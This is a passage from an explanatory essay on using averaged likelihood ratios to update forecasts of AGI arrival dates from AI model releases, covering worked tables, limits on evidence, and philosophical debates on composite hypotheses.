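| On trend | 0.505 | 0.542 | 0.93 | 0.8 |
| Below trend | 0.148 | 0.337 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

### The pull toward one

Averaged over the models, an above-trend release is 2.9 times as probable if AGI comes early as if it comes late. The ratio would be five if the short hypothesis were just the feedback story and the long one just the compute-limited story. Averaging also moves the ratios for the other two results closer to one.

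Averaging weakens the evidence because each hypothesis includes the other's models. The short hypothesis puts about 42% of its weight on models other than feedback, which give an above-trend release a probability of only 0.10 or 0.15. Including them lowers the short hypothesis's likelihood from 0.50 to 0.346 and the ratio from 5 to about 3.5. The long hypothesis puts some weight on the steady-trend and feedback models, which raises its likelihood from 0.10 to 0.121 and lowers the ratio further, to 2.9.

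Each model gives a release the same probability under both hypotheses, so the hypotheses differ only in the weights they give the models. The textbook *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) describes the equivalent case in statistics, in which two models have identical likelihood functions and only their prior distributions can vary. If the weights were also identical, the two averages would be equal and the ratio would be 1 for every possible release. If the short hypothesis had all its weight on the feedback model and the long hypothesis had all its weight on the compute-limited model, the ratio would be 5. The forecaster's weights fall between these two cases.

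On-trend releases barely help separate the two hypotheses, although the models give them different probabilities. The feedback model gives such a release a probability of 0.40, the lowest of any model, which counts against the short hypothesis. But the steady-trend model gives it 0.70 and has more weight under the short hypothesis than under the long one. The two effects nearly cancel, leaving a ratio of 0.93.

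Judging each hypothesis by its best-fitting model, as in the euro-coin mistake, gives a generalized likelihood ratio. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) mentions this as one way to extend the likelihood ratio to composite hypotheses. In the forecaster's example, the ratio would always equal one. The Feedback model fits an above-trend release best and belongs to both hypotheses, so the ratio would be 0.50 / 0.50. A model with 2.5% of the weight would count as much as one with 58%.

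### The forecaster's new beliefs

To update all three hypotheses, the forecaster also needs the middle one, which has weights of 0.092, 0.538, 0.246 and 0.123 on the four models. Its averaged likelihood for an above-trend release is 0.164. The forecaster multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood:

- short: 0.2775 × 0.346 = 0.096
- middle: 0.325 × 0.164 = 0.053
- long: 0.3975 × 0.121 = 0.048

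The products add up to 0.1975, the overall probability of an above-trend release. Dividing each product by that total gives the new beliefs, and the same calculation gives the beliefs after the other results.

| | Probability of this result | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| After an above-trend release | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| After an on-trend release | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
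| After a below-trend release | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.53 |

The above-trend release raises the odds of the short hypothesis against the long one from 0.70 to about 2, but the short hypothesis still has a probability slightly below one half. An on-trend release, the most probable result, changes hardly anything.

The three possible new beliefs, weighted by the probabilities of their results, must average to the old belief. For the short hypothesis, 0.1975 × 0.487 + 0.55 × 0.255 + 0.2525 × 0.163 is 0.2775, the old belief. If the two didn't match, the forecaster would have made a mistake somewhere. Someone who expects the next release to strengthen their belief in short timelines, whatever the result, is breaking the same rule.

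### The push away from one

Averaging moves the ratio toward one when the two hypotheses' leading models disagree about the release, and it can move the ratio away from one when they agree.

Suppose, in a separate example, that the leading model is the same under both hypotheses and gives a certain release a probability of 0.02. A minority model gives the release 0.40. The minority model has 20% of the weight under the short hypothesis but only 1% under the long one. Comparing the leading models alone gives 0.02 / 0.02, so the release looks irrelevant to the date. The averages are:

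- short: 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.096
- long: 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.0238

The ratio is 4.0, largely because the short hypothesis gives the minority model a fifth of its weight and the long hypothesis gives it very little. That model supplies 83% of the short hypothesis's probability for the release.

This happens only when the release is improbable under the leading model. The table varies the leading model's probability and keeps the rest of the example fixed.

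| Leading model's probability | Short average | Long average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 1.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.240 | 0.202 | 1.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.160 | 0.103 | 1.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.096 | 0.024 | 4.0 |
| 0.005 | 0.084 | 0.009 | 9.4 |
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.004 | 20 |

When the leading model assigns the release a reasonable probability, it largely determines both averages. As the release becomes less probable under the leading model, the ratio approaches 20, the minority model's 20% weight under the short hypothesis divided by its 1% weight under the long one.

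A release therefore pushes the ratio away from one only if few models allow it and those models are distributed unevenly between the hypotheses. METR's finding about Anthropic, which surprised even the AI Futures Project, could be evidence of this kind. If slower models gave the finding a much smaller chance than the feedback model did, most of the remaining explanations involve strong feedback, which is much more common in futures where the milestone comes early.

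A forecaster who considers only the most plausible model on each side would miss this. It is also easy to err in the other direction, since the ratio of 4.0 depends on the 1% weight, and few people can tell 1% from 3%.

If the rare release doesn't happen, the odds shift slightly toward the long hypothesis. That outcome has probability 0.904 under the short hypothesis and 0.976 under the long one, a ratio of 0.93. The forecaster should make this small update each time such a release could have happened and didn't.

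### Thin and sharp predictions

The short hypothesis does better in the rare case because it assigned the release four times as much probability beforehand. A hypothesis's probabilities for all possible results must add up to one, so a hypothesis that is compatible with everything has to spread its probability thinly. It then does worse than one that assigned more probability to what happened.

Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, use a coin to show why a hypothesis that is easier to prove wrong gains more support when its prediction comes true. A fair coin can produce any series of heads and tails, but a coin with two heads can only produce heads, so a single tail would refute the hypothesis that the coin has two heads. Five heads in a row have a probability of 1 if the coin has two heads and 1/32 if it is fair. The ratio is therefore 32 to 1 in favour of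 the two-headed coin, even though the result is also consistent with a fair one.

Jefferys and Berger apply the same reasoning to Galileo, who in 1608 rolled a ball down a slope from various heights and measured how far it flew off the end. A quadratic equation comes close to the seven distances in his notes, and nobody prefers the sixth-degree equation that matches all seven exactly. With seven adjustable numbers, the sixth-degree equation could have matched almost any seven distances, so it gave these particular ones a low probability. They conclude that a law with many adjustable numbers beats a simpler one only if its predictions are considerably more accurate. MacKay (2003) makes the general point that complex models must spread their probability over more possible data, so a simpler model that is also compatible with the data is favored even without a built-in preference for simplicity.

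A long hypothesis that explains every release after the fact is like the sixth-degree equation. Suppose a sceptic refuses to commit to any models and says that, if AGI is far away, anything might happen next year. If "anything" means a probability of one third for each of the three results, an on-trend release (the most probable result) favours the forecaster's short hypothesis by 0.505 / 0.333, or about 1.5. The same release slightly favoured the long hypothesis when that hypothesis had proper models. An above-trend release favours the short hypothesis by only about 1.04, because the vague hypothesis gives that result almost three times the probability that the long hypothesis with proper models does.

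A sharp hypothesis has an advantage only when its prediction is right. In the forecaster's example, the middle hypothesis is the sharpest of the three because more than half of its weight is on the steady trend. It gives an on-trend release a probability of 0.60, so it gains if the release is on trend and loses in both other cases.

### Why a ratio of averages is not an average of ratios

The forecaster averages the probabilities within each hypothesis and then divides. Dividing first, model by model, and then averaging the ratios would give 1 for every release, whatever the weights, so no release would be evidence for either hypothesis. For an above-trend release, for example, the feedback model gives 0.50 under both hypotheses and the steady trend gives 0.15 under both, so each has a ratio of 1, as do the other two models.

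Averaging the ratio over every pairing of a short model with a long model is no better. If the forecaster weights each of the sixteen pairs by the product of its two models' weights, the average ratio of short to long is 3.1, and the average ratio of long to short is 0.52. These results contradict each other, because a release that is 3.1 times as probable under the short hypothesis must be 1 / 3.1, or 0.32, times as probable under the long one.

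Averaging ratios does work in one case, when the denominator is the same for every model in the average. Alan Turing used Bayes factors to judge evidence about enemy ciphers, and I. J. Good was his main statistical assistant in 1941. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, Good (1979) recalls that they sometimes needed a theorem about weighted averages of factors when a hypothesis was composite. *List of Properties*, a declassified paper on these methods, gives this condition for the theorem.

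The condition holds when the rival is a simple hypothesis, but it fails for the long hypothesis, which is itself an average. For example, suppose the forecaster compares the whole short hypothesis with the compute-limited model alone, which gives an above-trend release a probability of 0.10. The four ratios are 5, 1.5, 1 and 1, and their weighted average is about 3.5, the same as 0.346 / 0.10.

There is also a correct way to write the forecaster's 2.9 as an average, using ratios of weights in place of ratios of likelihoods:

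P(E|S) / P(E|L) = sum over models of P(M|E,L) × [ P(M|S) / P(M|L) ]

In this formula, P(M|E,L) is the model's share of the long hypothesis after the release. To get it, we divide the model's product in the first table of this section by the total. For example, Feedback's share is 0.013 / 0.121, or about 10%. The square brackets contain the model's weight under the short hypothesis divided by its weight under the long one.

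| Model | Short weight / long weight | Share of the long hypothesis after an above-trend release |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 22.9 | 0.104 |
| Steady trend | 1.43 | 0.273 |
| Compute-limited | 0.19 | 0.312 |
| Missing ingredient | 0.095 | 0.312 |

Multiplying across and adding gives 2.38 + 0.39 + 0.06 + 0.03, or about 2.9. The formula is the definition of the ratio, with each term in the numerator multiplied and divided by that model's long weight.

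### The largest possible ratio

The shares in the formula are never negative and add up to one, so the ratio for any release is a weighted average of the ratios of weights and lies between the smallest and the largest of them. In the forecaster's case, no release can favour the short hypothesis over the long one by more than 22.9 to 1, or the long over the short by more than 1 / 0.095, which is about 10.5 to 1.

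The largest ratio, 22.9, would come from a release that only the feedback model allows, which would prove that model true. Even then, the long hypothesis would not be ruled out, because it gives the feedback model a weight of 0.025. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.70 by 22.9 gives odds of 16 to 1 for short against long. This matches the forecaster's original table of arrival dates, in which the feedback model gave the milestone an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 5% chance of arriving after 2040 or never. A release could therefore never raise the short hypothesis above 80%. Proof of the missing-ingredient model would lower the short hypothesis to 5% and leave the long hypothesis at 75%.

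The proof assumes that a release depends on the arrival date only through the model. Once we know which model is true, learning whether the milestone arrived in 2029 or 2045 must not change the probability of the release. If this holds, the most a forecaster can learn from a release is which model is true, and the models don't determine the date.

The data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, rests on the same assumption. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves it for a chain of two variables, X and then Y, in which Y depends only on X. If two distributions over X pass through the same process, even a random one, the resulting distributions over Y are never easier to tell apart than the originals. Here X is the progress model and Y is the release. The short and long weights are the two distributions over X, and the table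 of release probabilities is the process. The paper measures how different two distributions are with a family of quantities called Rényi divergences, one of which is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions give the same outcome.

The limit gives a quick test of claims about a release. Someone who claims that a release multiplies the odds of the short hypothesis over the long one by 50 must believe that some progress model is at least 50 times as common among early arrivals as among late ones, and they should be able to describe that model.

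### Expected evidence in bits

The limit of 22.9 applies to the best imaginable release. A forecaster may also want to know how much they are likely to learn from the next release, which requires averaging over its possible results. Ratios are awkward to average, because a ratio of 4 and a ratio of 1/4 are equally strong evidence in opposite directions but have an average above 2. Logarithms solve this problem. Arbital explains that when evidence is measured in bits, each likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 adds one bit. A ratio of 4 is therefore two bits, a ratio of 1/4 is minus two bits, and their average is zero.

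Turing used the same idea with logarithms to base 10 and called the unit a ban, after Banbury, the town where a printer made the codebreakers' score sheets. He measured evidence in tenths of a ban, or decibans. Good says in *Weight of Evidence* that a deciban, a factor of about 5/4, is roughly the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive. By that standard, the evidence from the forecaster's on-trend release, a factor of 0.93, is too weak to notice.

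In bits, the three possible results count as follows for the short hypothesis:

| Release | Ratio | Bits | Probability if short is true | Probability if long is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above trend | 2.86 | +1.52 | 0.346 | 0.121 |
| On trend | 0.93 | −0.10 | 0.505 | 0.542 |
| Below trend | 0.44 | −1.19 | 0.148 | 0.337 |

If the short hypothesis is true, the expected evidence for it is 0.346 × 1.52 − 0.505 × 0.10 − 0.148 × 1.19, or about 0.30 bits, which corresponds to a ratio of only 1.2. If the long hypothesis is true, the expected evidence for it is about 0.27 bits.

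If the short hypothesis is true, there is still a 65% chance (0.505 + 0.148) that the release will be on or below trend and count against it, usually by very little. The average is positive because the gain from an above-trend release more than makes up for these losses.

Turing noticed that the expected evidence for a true hypothesis is never negative. He also proved that the expected Bayes factor in favour of a false hypothesis is exactly 1. Good illustrates the second result with a die that is either fair or loaded to land on six a third of the time. A six has a factor of 2 in favour of loading, and any other number has a factor of 4/5. If the die is fair, the expected factor is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5, which is 1. The factor for a false hypothesis is usually below 1, which correctly counts against it, but it is occasionally large and misleading. If the long hypothesis is true, the forecaster's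 release has a 12% chance of a result that favours the short hypothesis by 2.9 to 1.

### The limit on expected evidence

The expected evidence also has an upper limit, and the proof takes only a few steps. Suppose an oracle told the forecaster both the release and the true model. The probability of learning "feedback, and an above-trend release" is 0.577 × 0.50 under the short hypothesis and 0.025 × 0.50 under the long one. The 0.50 cancels, leaving 22.9, the ratio of the weights. The release therefore adds nothing for someone who already knows the model, and the evidence from learning both is the evidence from learning the model alone. If the short hypothesis is true, its expected value is:

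sum over models of P(M|S) × log₂ [ P(M|S) / P(M|L) ] = 2.47 bits

This sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the short weights from the long ones, another member of the family that van Erven and Harremoës study. The forecaster could also learn the same facts in two steps, first the release and then the model. Bits of evidence add, so the expected evidence from the two steps must total 2.47 bits. Learning the model is an experiment, so by Turing's result its expected evidence can't be negative, and the expected evidence from the release can't exceed 2.47 bits.

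In the forecaster's example, the release supplies 0.30 of the 2.47 bits, or 12%, and the oracle supplies the other 2.17. The release's share is small because it is weak evidence about which model is true. Feedback produces an above-trend result only half the time, and a steady trend with ordinary scatter sometimes produces one too.

Turing calculated the expected evidence from Banburismus, the procedure that used the Banbury sheets, before the codebreakers relied on it, and Good describes expected evidence as a criterion for the value of an experimental design. A forecaster can use it in the same way to decide what to measure. If the short hypothesis is true, recording only whether the release was above trend, which merges the other two bands, gives an expected 0.25 bits, while recording only whether it was below trend gives 0.13. Merging bands never increases the expected evidence, which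 is the data processing inequality again, but the second merger loses much more than the first. If METR could publish only one of the two facts, the forecaster should want to know whether the release was above trend.

The same method shows whether to add a second measure that separates the compute-limited model from the missing-ingredient one. Both models make an early arrival improbable. Treating them as a single model lowers the 2.47 bits by only about 0.01, so even a perfect test for telling them apart would barely help decide between short and long if the short hypothesis is true. If the long hypothesis is true, the test would add at most 0.06 bits. A better test of whether AI is speeding up AI research could add much more, because the two sets of weights differ mainly in how much they give to feedback.

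The expected value is a poor guide to how much evidence one release will provide. In an example from Good, the evidence for the true hypothesis averages 16 decibans, a factor of 40. If the evidence follows a bell curve, it has a one in six chance of falling below 4 decibans, a factor of 2.5, and the same chance of exceeding 28, a factor of about 630. Good calls this spread disturbing in radar, where a mistaken signal can be serious.

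### When the date matters beyond the model

Both limits fail if the probability of the release still depends on the date within a model. This usually happens because a model is too broad. The feedback model, for example, includes futures in which AI speeds up research a great deal and futures in which it helps only a little. Strong feedback brings the milestone sooner and makes above-trend releases more common, so even within the feedback model, such a release is more probable if the milestone arrives by 2030.

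Suppose the forecaster divides feedback's prior of 0.20 equally between a strong and a weak version. These invented figures agree with the original ones when averaged:

| Version | By 2030 | 2031–2040 | After 2040 or never | Above-trend release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feedback | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Weak feedback | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Among futures with feedback, the above-trend release has a probability of 0.54 if the milestone arrives by 2030 and 0.34 if it arrives after 2040 or never. The forecaster's original calculation used 0.50 for both. With five models instead of four, the ratio for an above-trend release rises from 2.9 to 3.1. The upper limit rises much more, from 22.9 to about 136, because strong feedback is extremely rare under the long hypothesis.

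The limit therefore depends on the forecaster's list of models, and splitting a model into versions can only raise it or leave it unchanged. Splitting is worthwhile when the versions differ in both the arrival dates and the releases they predict. If they differ in only one, the ratio for the release stays the same.

Some observations bear directly on the date, and no reasonable way of splitting a hypothesis into models changes what they show. An AI that does 95% of remote jobs in 2029 is the milestone, so its release settles the question under every model, and the limit of 22.9 doesn't apply. Likewise, if 2031 begins without the milestone, the short hypothesis is false even if feedback is real.

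A release can also show how far away the milestone is without showing which model is right. Under the steady trend, the arrival date depends on the time horizon that the milestone requires. Suppose a company releases an AI with a horizon of one working month, and it handles most remote jobs in trials. The forecaster would then expect the milestone earlier under the steady trend, although the trend hasn't changed. To account for this, the forecaster needs separate versions of the steady trend for different requirements, each with its own probability of such trials succeeding.

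An impressive release might also bring the milestone forward by persuading investors to pay for more chips. The forecaster can include this effect by estimating, for each model, how the arrival dates would differ with and without the release. For an ordinary yearly release the effect is probably small compared with the uncertainty in the weights, but it could matter for one that changed how much the whole industry spends.

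## How far the ratio depends on the weights

The forecaster calculated the ratio of 2.9 for an above-trend release from eight weights and the four probabilities that the progress models assign to the release. The weights are opinions, since nobody can count arrivals that haven't happened. Some statisticians and philosophers therefore hold that a composite hypothesis has no likelihood of its own, and that a ratio like 2.9 measures the opinions of whoever chose the weights as much as the evidence.

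### Likelihoodism

According to the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking stated in 1965, an observation supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. The statistician Richard Royall used this law as the basis for a method of interpreting data, in which a ratio above 8 is fairly strong evidence and a ratio above 32 is strong. Apart from a few special cases, he applied the law only to simple hypotheses.

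People who accept this restriction are called likelihoodists, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains their reasons. They accept a likelihood only if the hypothesis logically implies the data or implies an exact chance for every possible result. "The chance of heads is 65%" meets this standard, but "the chance of heads is either 65% or 75%" doesn't, because its prediction depends on how probable each value is, and likelihoodists consider those probabilities too subjective. They want scientists to publish objective likelihoods and let readers combine them with their own priors.

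Vieland (2016), in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, gives the example of a coin that lands heads twice in ten tosses. This result is 6.9 times as probable with a 20% chance of heads as with a fair coin, and 4.4 times as probable with a 10% chance. A likelihoodist can report both ratios but can't combine them into one ratio for the hypothesis that the coin is biased toward tails.

By this standard, the short and long hypotheses both fail, and so do most of the progress models. The steady trend comes closest to passing because its bell curve implies an exact probability for each band. But the feedback model's 0.50 probability of an above-trend release is a judgement.

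The Stanford Encyclopedia does not adopt the restriction. Its special law of likelihood covers only simple hypotheses, but its general law applies to each person's probabilities, even when people disagree about the likelihoods. Under the general law, 2.9 is the strength of the evidence for the invented forecaster, and someone with different weights can correctly report a different number. Anyone who quotes such a ratio should say whose weights produced it.

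### Sober's fallback and Fitelson's objection

The philosopher Elliott Sober accepts the likelihoodists' worry but not their whole programme. According to Pfeifer's review of Sober's 2008 book *Evidence and Evolution*, Sober would use Bayes' rule wherever the probabilities have an objective basis. Where they don't, he would compare the likelihoods of specific rivals and say nothing about how probable each one is. For composite hypotheses, which in his view have no objective likelihood, he recommends model selection methods such as the Akaike Information Criterion, which estimates how well a model fitted to old data would predict new data of the same kind.

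Model selection could help a forecaster choose which of two curves better predicts next year's time horizons. But that curve could occur under either timeline hypothesis, so the forecaster would still need to know how common it is among early arrivals and among late ones.

Branden Fitelson, another philosopher, objects to the law of likelihood itself. Suppose someone draws a card from an ordinary deck and tells us only that it is a spade. The probability of drawing a spade is 1 if the card is the ace of spades and one half if the card is black. The law therefore favours "ace of spades" over "black", although every spade is black and only one is the ace. Sober replies that we can calculate the probabilities of both hypotheses here, so we should use Bayes' rule, and that the law is only for cases where we can't calculate them. Pfeifer finds this strange, since it means trusting the law only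 where nobody can check it.

The card example works only if both hypotheses can be true. AGI can't arrive both by 2030 and after 2040, so if a release proved the long hypothesis, the release would have zero probability under the short one. Fitelson also offers a weaker law, which he says all Bayesians can accept. It adds the condition that the observation be no more probable if the favoured hypothesis is false than if its rival is false. The forecaster's above-trend release meets this condition, because its probability is 0.14 if the short hypothesis is false and 0.25 if the long one is false.

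### The case for averaging

The statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that a likelihood criterion can, with probability one, find strong evidence against a true hypothesis. Loewer (1978), in *On The Likelihood Principle and a Supposed Antinomy*, replied that Birnbaum's example involves composite hypotheses, and that from a Bayesian point of view only averaging adequately assesses the support for such hypotheses.

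Suppose someone draws the seven of clubs from an ordinary deck of cards. An ordinary deck gives that card a probability of 1/52, and a trick deck of 52 sevens of clubs gives it a probability of 1. The draw therefore favors that trick deck over an ordinary one by 52 to 1. Whatever card comes up, some trick deck gives it a probability of 1. If we score the hypothesis "this is some trick deck" by its best-fitting version, the evidence always counts 52 to 1 against an ordinary deck, even when the deck is ordinary.

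Averaging over the trick decks removes the paradox. If all 52 are equally probable, "some trick deck" gives the seven of clubs a probability of 1/52, the same as an ordinary deck does. The ratio is 1, which is right, because drawing one card can't show whether the rest of the deck matches it.

The weights in this example are uncontroversial because nothing distinguishes one trick deck from another. Progress models are not interchangeable, so Loewer's argument shows that a forecaster needs weights but doesn't show which ones to use.

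### Judging each hypothesis by its best-fitting model

Some statisticians have tried to handle composite hypotheses without weights by comparing the highest likelihood within each hypothesis. Zhang (2009), in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*, applies this rule to a trial in which a new treatment succeeded for 9 of 17 patients. The standard treatment succeeds about 20% of the time, so Zhang compares the hypothesis that the new success rate is above 20% with the hypothesis that it isn't. The best-fitting rate is 9/17, or 53%, under the first hypothesis and 20% under the second. The data are 91 times as probable at 53% as at 20%, which Zhang reads as strong evidence that the new treatment is better.

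Averaging gives a ratio of about 270 for the same data if every success rate within each hypothesis is equally probable. But someone who thinks the treatment either does nothing or raises the rate to 25% would get a ratio of 4.4. Zhang objects to this dependence on outside information.

Zhang derives the rule from two axioms. If every version of one hypothesis fits the data better than every version of another, the data support the first over the second. And if the data support a narrow hypothesis over a rival, they also support any broader hypothesis that the narrow one implies over that rival. So the data support whichever hypothesis contains the single best-fitting version. Zhang acknowledges that the axioms don't require measuring the strength of that support by the ratio of best fits.

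Averaging can break the second axiom. For the Belgian euro coin, "lands heads 60% of the time" had a likelihood ratio of 2.7 against a fair coin. "Biased", with every percentage other than 50 equally probable, had a ratio of only 0.47, even though a 60% coin is biased. Its ratio was low because most of the percentages it includes fit the data badly. If "fair" and "biased" start at 50% each, the data raise the probability of the 60% coin from 0.5% to 1.8% and lower that of "biased" from 50% to 32%, so "biased" is still more probable than the 60% coin. The axiom is reasonable as a rule about how probable hypotheses are, but a likelihood ratio measures how much the odds change.

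Vieland has three objections to summarising evidence by the best fit. If the composite hypothesis includes its simple rival as a limit, the ratio can never fall below 1, so the evidence can never favour the rival. The ratio also grows with the number of adjustable quantities. Finally, it can fall when new data point the same way as the old. Two heads in ten tosses give a ratio of 6.9 for "biased toward tails" against a fair coin, and four heads in another ten give 1.2, but six heads in all twenty tosses give only 5.2.

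Bickel (2014), in *Model fusion and multiple testing in the likelihood paradigm*, defends a version of the rule but says it remains controversial, partly because its result can differ markedly from the change in odds. He proves that it is the only measure that respects logical implication and equals the change in odds for some choice of weights. His proof puts all the weight on the best-fitting version of each hypothesis, which nobody can identify before seeing the data.

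For timelines the rule is useless as it stands, because the two hypotheses share all four models and the ratio is always exactly 1.

The forecaster could drop models with very little weight, but the result would then depend on where they draw the line:

| Models dropped from a hypothesis | Above trend | On trend | Below trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Those with less than 5% of its weight | 3.3 | 1 | 1 |
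| Those with less than 10% of its weight | 3.3 | 1 | 0.38 |

A cutoff of 5% removes feedback from the long hypothesis, so its best model for an above-trend release becomes the steady trend, and the ratio is 0.50 / 0.15. A cutoff of 10% also removes the compute-limited model from the short hypothesis, which then has no model that predicts a below-trend release well. Choosing a cutoff still requires weights, and the rule uses them more crudely, because it treats a model with 9% of the weight as either impossible or as good as any other, depending on the cutoff.

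### What other weights do to the ratio

The forecaster has to choose weights, so it is useful to know how much they affect the ratio. Someone who holds the long hypothesis might expect AI to speed up AI research, but also expect good ideas to get harder to find just as quickly. Under the long hypothesis, this person gives the feedback model a weight of 0.25, compared with the forecaster's 0.025. The steady trend gets 0.20, and the compute-limited and missing-ingredient models get 0.275 each.

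Someone else might hold the short hypothesis more cautiously, expecting AGI by 2030 mainly because current trends continue. This person's weights under the short hypothesis are 0.35 for feedback, 0.50 for the steady trend, 0.10 for compute-limited and 0.05 for the missing ingredient. These people and their weights are as illustrative as the forecaster. All of them accept the forecaster's table of release probabilities, but their ratios of short to long differ:

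| Short weights | Long weights | Above trend | On trend | Below trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's | Forecaster's | 2.9 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Forecaster's | More feedback | 1.65 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Cautious | Forecaster's | 2.2 | 1.04 | 0.50 |
| Cautious | More feedback | 1.26 | 1.10 | 0.62 |

So people who agree about what every model predicts can still report ratios anywhere from 1.26 to 2.9 for the same above-trend release, because they disagree about which models lead to early and late arrivals. Observing the release doesn't resolve that disagreement.

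The forecaster can find out which weights matter by writing the averaged likelihood of an above-trend release in a shorter form:

0.10 + 0.40 × (weight on feedback) + 0.05 × (weight on the steady trend)

Every model assigns the release a probability of at least 0.10, and only the feedback model assigns it much more. People who disagree only about how to split the weight between the compute-limited and missing-ingredient models will get the same ratio for this release.

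The ratio is also more sensitive to the weights under the hypothesis that makes the release less probable. Moving 0.10 of the weight from the compute-limited model to the feedback model under the long hypothesis lowers the ratio from 2.9 to about 2.2. Moving 0.10 in the opposite direction under the short hypothesis lowers it only to about 2.5.

The ratio is most sensitive to the weights when a release is rare, so the large ratios that rare releases can produce are among the least reliable a forecaster can report. In the earlier example of a minority model, with 20% of the weight under the short hypothesis and 1% under the long one, the ratio was 4.0 when the leading model gave the release a probability of 0.02. Raising the 1% weight to 3% lowers the ratio to 3.1. If the leading model gives the release a probability of only 0.005, the same change lowers the ratio from 9.4 to 5.0.

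### What unusual weights commit someone to

A forecaster who chooses weights that bring the ratio close to one also has to change other beliefs. If the forecaster raises the weight on the feedback model to 0.25 under the long hypothesis, but keeps the weights under the other two hypotheses and the probabilities of all three, the overall probability of the feedback model has to rise from 0.20 to 0.29. The chance of an arrival after 2040 or never, if the feedback model is right, has to rise from 5% to 34%.

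With the cautious short weights as well, the feedback model leads to an early arrival 43% of the time and a late one 44%. Someone with these beliefs sees AI speeding up AI research as hardly a reason to expect AGI soon, so an above-trend release should barely change their odds. A person who reports a ratio of 1.26 and also argues that feedback would bring AGI within a few years should change one of those claims.

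### When the range settles the direction

Biologists face a similar difficulty when they ask whether natural selection or pure chance shaped a trait. Selection can be weak or strong, so "selection" is a composite hypothesis. Pfeifer reports Sober's finding that some evidence favours selection however strong selection is, although the size of the ratio depends on that strength. Royall made the more general point that, unless every version of one hypothesis fits the data better than every version of the other, the odds can move either way depending on the weights.

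Hypotheses that share all their models never meet Royall's condition. With no limits on the weights, the ratio for an above-trend release could be anything from 0.2 to 5. But the weights are limited if people agree on how likely each progress model is to lead to an early or late arrival. In the forecaster's table of arrival dates, the odds of an arrival by 2030 against one after 2040 or never are 16 for feedback, 1 for the steady trend, 0.13 for the compute-limited model, and 0.07 for the missing ingredient. A model's short weight divided by its long weight equals these odds times a constant that is the same for all four models. Whatever priors someone gives the models, feedback therefore has the highest ratio of short weight to long weight, followed by the steady trend.

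The models come in nearly the same order when ranked by the probability they give to an above-trend release, with feedback at 0.50, the steady trend at 0.15, and the other two tied at 0.10. Such a release therefore shifts belief toward models that are more common among early arrivals. This favours the short hypothesis for any priors on the four models, except in cases such as giving one model all the probability, where the ratio is exactly 1. By the same argument, a below-trend release favours the long hypothesis.

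Two people who accept both of the forecaster's tables can still get different ratios if they weight the models differently. One who assigns prior probabilities of 0.05 to the feedback model, 0.35 to the steady-trend model, and 0.30 to each of the other two gets a ratio of 2.0 for an above-trend release. Another who assigns 0.50 to feedback, 0.20 to the steady trend, and 0.15 to each of the others gets 3.1. The second ratio is only about one and a half times the first, although the priors on feedback differ by a factor of ten.

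For an on-trend release the two orders don't match, because the steady trend gives it the highest probability and feedback the lowest. The two people get ratios of 1.09 and 0.83, so they also disagree about which hypothesis the release favours. Other reasonable people will be split in the same way, but the effect will be too small to matter.

The table of four pairs of weights gives a similar picture without assuming that people agree on arrival dates. The ratio is above 1 for an above-trend release and below 1 for a below-trend release in all four pairs, but for an on-trend release it is above 1 in some pairs and below 1 in others. Larger disagreements could still reverse the direction. If the long hypothesis gave the steady trend a weight of 0.20, an above-trend release would stop favouring the forecaster's short hypothesis once the long hypothesis gave feedback a weight above 0.59. For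 the cautious short hypothesis, that threshold would be 0.39.

Even when different weights move the odds in the same direction, they can make different hypotheses more probable. The forecaster's prior odds are 0.70 for short against long. If an above-trend release has a ratio of 2.9, it raises the odds to 2.0, and the short hypothesis becomes more probable. If the ratio is 1.26, the odds rise only to 0.88, and the long hypothesis remains more probable.

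### How to report a ratio

A forecaster should publish the probability of each possible release under each model separately from the weights. Likelihoodists similarly tell scientists to report likelihoods and leave the priors to readers. Critics can then dispute either the probabilities or the weights. If a critic thinks feedback would produce an above-trend release 80% of the time, they can dispute the 0.50 directly. If they think feedback is more common among late arrivals, they can change the weights and keep the rest.

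Publishing the numbers this way lets readers calculate their own ratio. For example, a reader might give feedback a weight of 0.45 and the steady trend 0.40 under the short hypothesis, and 0.10 and 0.30 under the long one. The shorter formula then gives an above-trend release a probability of 0.30 under the short hypothesis and 0.155 under the long one, so this reader's ratio is about 1.9.

The forecaster should then give a range of ratios, using weights that people hold. The full arithmetic range of 0.2 to 5 includes a short hypothesis that gives feedback no weight and a long one that gives it all the weight, which hardly anyone believes. A better range comes from asking a few people who favour each hypothesis for their weights, before the release if possible, and calculating the ratio for every pairing. The forecaster should report both ends of this range, since an average would hide the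 disagreement, and say which weight causes most of the difference.

Bickel gives a scale for describing the ratio in words, on which 1 to 2 is negligible evidence, 2 to 4 is weak, 4 to 8 is moderate and 8 to 32 is strong. The forecaster's range for an above-trend release runs from negligible to weak, so "at most weak evidence for AGI by 2030" is a fair description. "Strong evidence" would be wrong under any of the four pairs of weights. For an on-trend release, the forecaster should report 0.93 to 1.10 and call it no evidence either way, even if their own weights slightly favour one side.

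## Changing the weights after a release

An above-trend release raises the odds of the short hypothesis against the long one. It also shifts weight within each hypothesis toward the models that gave the release a higher probability. The forecaster needs these new weights to judge the next release.

A model's new weight is its share of the hypothesis's averaged likelihood, which the forecaster has already worked out for the long hypothesis:

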